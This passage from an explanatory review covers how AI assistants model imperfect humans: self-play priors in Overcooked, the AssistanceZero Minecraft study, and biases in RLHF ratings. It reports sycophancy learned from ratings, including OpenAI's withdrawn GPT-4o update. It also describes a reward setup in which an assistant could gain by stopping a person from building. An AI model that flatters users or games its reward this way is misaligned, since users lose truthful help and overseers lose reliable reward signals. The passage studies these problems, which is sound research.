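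But the assumptions don't have to be exact. In many of the simulations, the program did better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. Rough psychological knowledge may therefore be a more useful prior than a general formula. All of this evidence comes from simulated people, because researchers can't look up a real person's true goals to check the program's answer.

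Collins and colleagues suggest resource rationality as a more general starting point, since many separate biases might follow from that one assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that researchers can do this in practice. They also object to a version of the idea that explains biases as good solutions to problems our ancestors faced, because it assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

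### Using self-play to build a model of people

Self-play can also help build a human model. A behavioral clone that starts from random weights has to learn the basics of a task from human data, which leaves less data for learning how people differ from a perfect player. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained an agent by self-play across many different Overcooked kitchens, then used its network as the starting point for a clone. They assumed only that human play is closer to perfect than to random.

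A clone that started from self-play was tuned on 20 games played by a simulated human. It delivered soup, and its score was much closer to the simulated human's than that of an ordinary clone trained on the same games, which never delivered any.

Yet both clones had nearly the same average error in predicting the player's moves. The player stood still about 55% of the time, and the ordinary clone kept its error low mainly by predicting that the player would stand still. A model can therefore predict people fairly well and still be useless as a practice partner.

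Yang and colleagues trained agents as best responses to the different clones and tested them in five new kitchens. Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest in almost all of them, sometimes by small margins, while agents trained with the ordinary clone did worse than plain self-play agents. The researchers tested the agents only with the simulated player. The method suits Overcooked because people there differ from self-play agents mainly in speed rather than strategy. It would probably help less in Hanabi, where self-play leads to conventions that people don't use.

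### AssistanceZero: helping to build an unknown house

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant can therefore gain by watching the person before it acts, and it has no reason to impress them with work that doesn't help.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained assistants to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the house's blueprint. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each incorrect one loses a point. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so the assistant can't consider them one by one.

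The training method, also called AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search has to compute the reward and the result of each move, but here both depend on the hidden blueprint. The network therefore also learns to predict which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions to plan.

When the researchers used PPO, the learning algorithm from the driving experiments, the assistant mostly learned to do nothing, because most of the blocks it tried were wrong. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself. The best PPO assistant built 7% of the house with a simulated partner, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero.

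The assistant also needed a simulated person to practice with. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight human models. Two maximized reward, three were clones, and three used piKL, the method from Diplomacy that combines a clone with planning. The table shows both reward-maximizing models and the clone and piKL models that learned from all 18 sessions.

| Human model | Error in predicting people building alone | House completed after 10 minutes |
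|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Noisily rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Behavioral clone | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two reward-maximizing models built too quickly and predicted people badly. Assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other human models. The clone predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors added up. The piKL models predicted people almost as well, built at close to human speed and produced the best assistants overall.

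Sixteen people then each built a house four times: alone, with the piKL-trained assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They rated the piKL-trained assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone. Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When a person removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant removed the others.

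The imitator learned from only nine recorded sessions of human help, so more data might have narrowed the gap. The researchers also didn't compare their assistant with one trained by RLHF, which is hard to apply to single moves such as a step to the left.

The blueprint makes this task easier than most real requests because people couldn't be mistaken or undecided about which house they wanted, even if they built it clumsily. The study therefore supports using a realistic model of how people carry out their plans, but it doesn't address cases like the snack, where it is unclear what the person really wants.

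### Flattery learned from ratings

RLHF takes people's judgments much more at face value. Developers usually fit the reward model with the noisy-rational formula, which treats a rater's choice between two answers as a noisy sign of which is better. Anything else that sways raters then counts as quality, just as the snack's pull counted as value.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several such influences, including an answer's length, formatting and how it begins. Another is sycophancy, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, even at the expense of the truth. According to the book, developers find length and formatting easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which they often don't think to cover in the criteria they give raters.

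Reinforcement learning can turn a slight bias in raters' choices into a strong bias in the model. Suppose raters choose the flattering version of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. The reward model then gives flattery a bonus of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If developers train the language model with a KL penalty of strength λ = 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer grow by a factor of exp(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that flattered users 10% of the time before this training would do so about 86% of the time afterward.

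The reward model can add to the problem by exaggerating a pattern in the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a way to detect this by comparing how strongly a feature is linked to people's choices and to the reward model's choices.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

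If developers knew how much flattery swayed raters, they could subtract that amount (0.41 in the example) from the reward. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbots' answers, warns that the influence of style is hard to separate from real preference. Someone who likes a warm answer may be swayed by flattery or may want warmth, and the votes look the same. Developers can still learn a lot from ratings, but to decide which influences to remove, they need other evidence, such as whether the advice turned out to be correct.

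### Raters who prefer typical text

Raters also tend to prefer familiar, typical text to unusual text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and says it can make a trained model's answers less varied.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. In the earlier complaint example, the penalty preserved the balance between friendly replies (60%) and formal ones (39%) because both got the same reward. If raters chose the friendly reply 51% of the time because it seemed more typical, it would get a reward bonus of 0.04. At λ = 0.01, the trained model would then give the friendly reply about 99% of the time.

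*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for a choice in which every option should be equally likely, models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. For some prompts, no available randomness setting could have overcome this preference. The paper traces the loss of variety to the training that teaches models to follow instructions. That training involves more than ratings, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss comes from raters' taste.

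Models can often describe variety they fail to produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends asking for, for example, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picking one at random according to those probabilities. This suggests that the variety learned from human text can remain after later training. Developers who want varied answers should therefore try to preserve that prior and give less weight to raters' preference for familiar answers.

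### Assistants that expect people to be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with a large collection of real human decisions. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and the other models tested predicted that people would behave more like expected-value maximizers than they do, even though language models are trained on a vast amount of text about human mistakes. These models are now old, so the size of the error may be different in newer ones.

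For example, a 60% chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $60, but many people would rather have $50 for certain. An assistant that expects its user to maximize expected value might treat the safe choice as a mistake and keep recommending the gamble, even if the user simply dislikes risk. This is the opposite of the error in the snack example, where an assistant might take a mistake for a preference.

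Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models' own choices with experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks that depend on preferences, but the advanced large models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, such as judging probabilities. Asking the models to decide rationally reduced their biases.

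That instruction may improve an assistant's own judgment of probabilities, but the assistant still needs a realistic picture of its user. A retirement adviser, for instance, should calculate investment returns correctly but expect that its client may panic and sell when the market falls. It can learn to expect this from records of what people actually chose, and can then suggest a plan the client will stick to.
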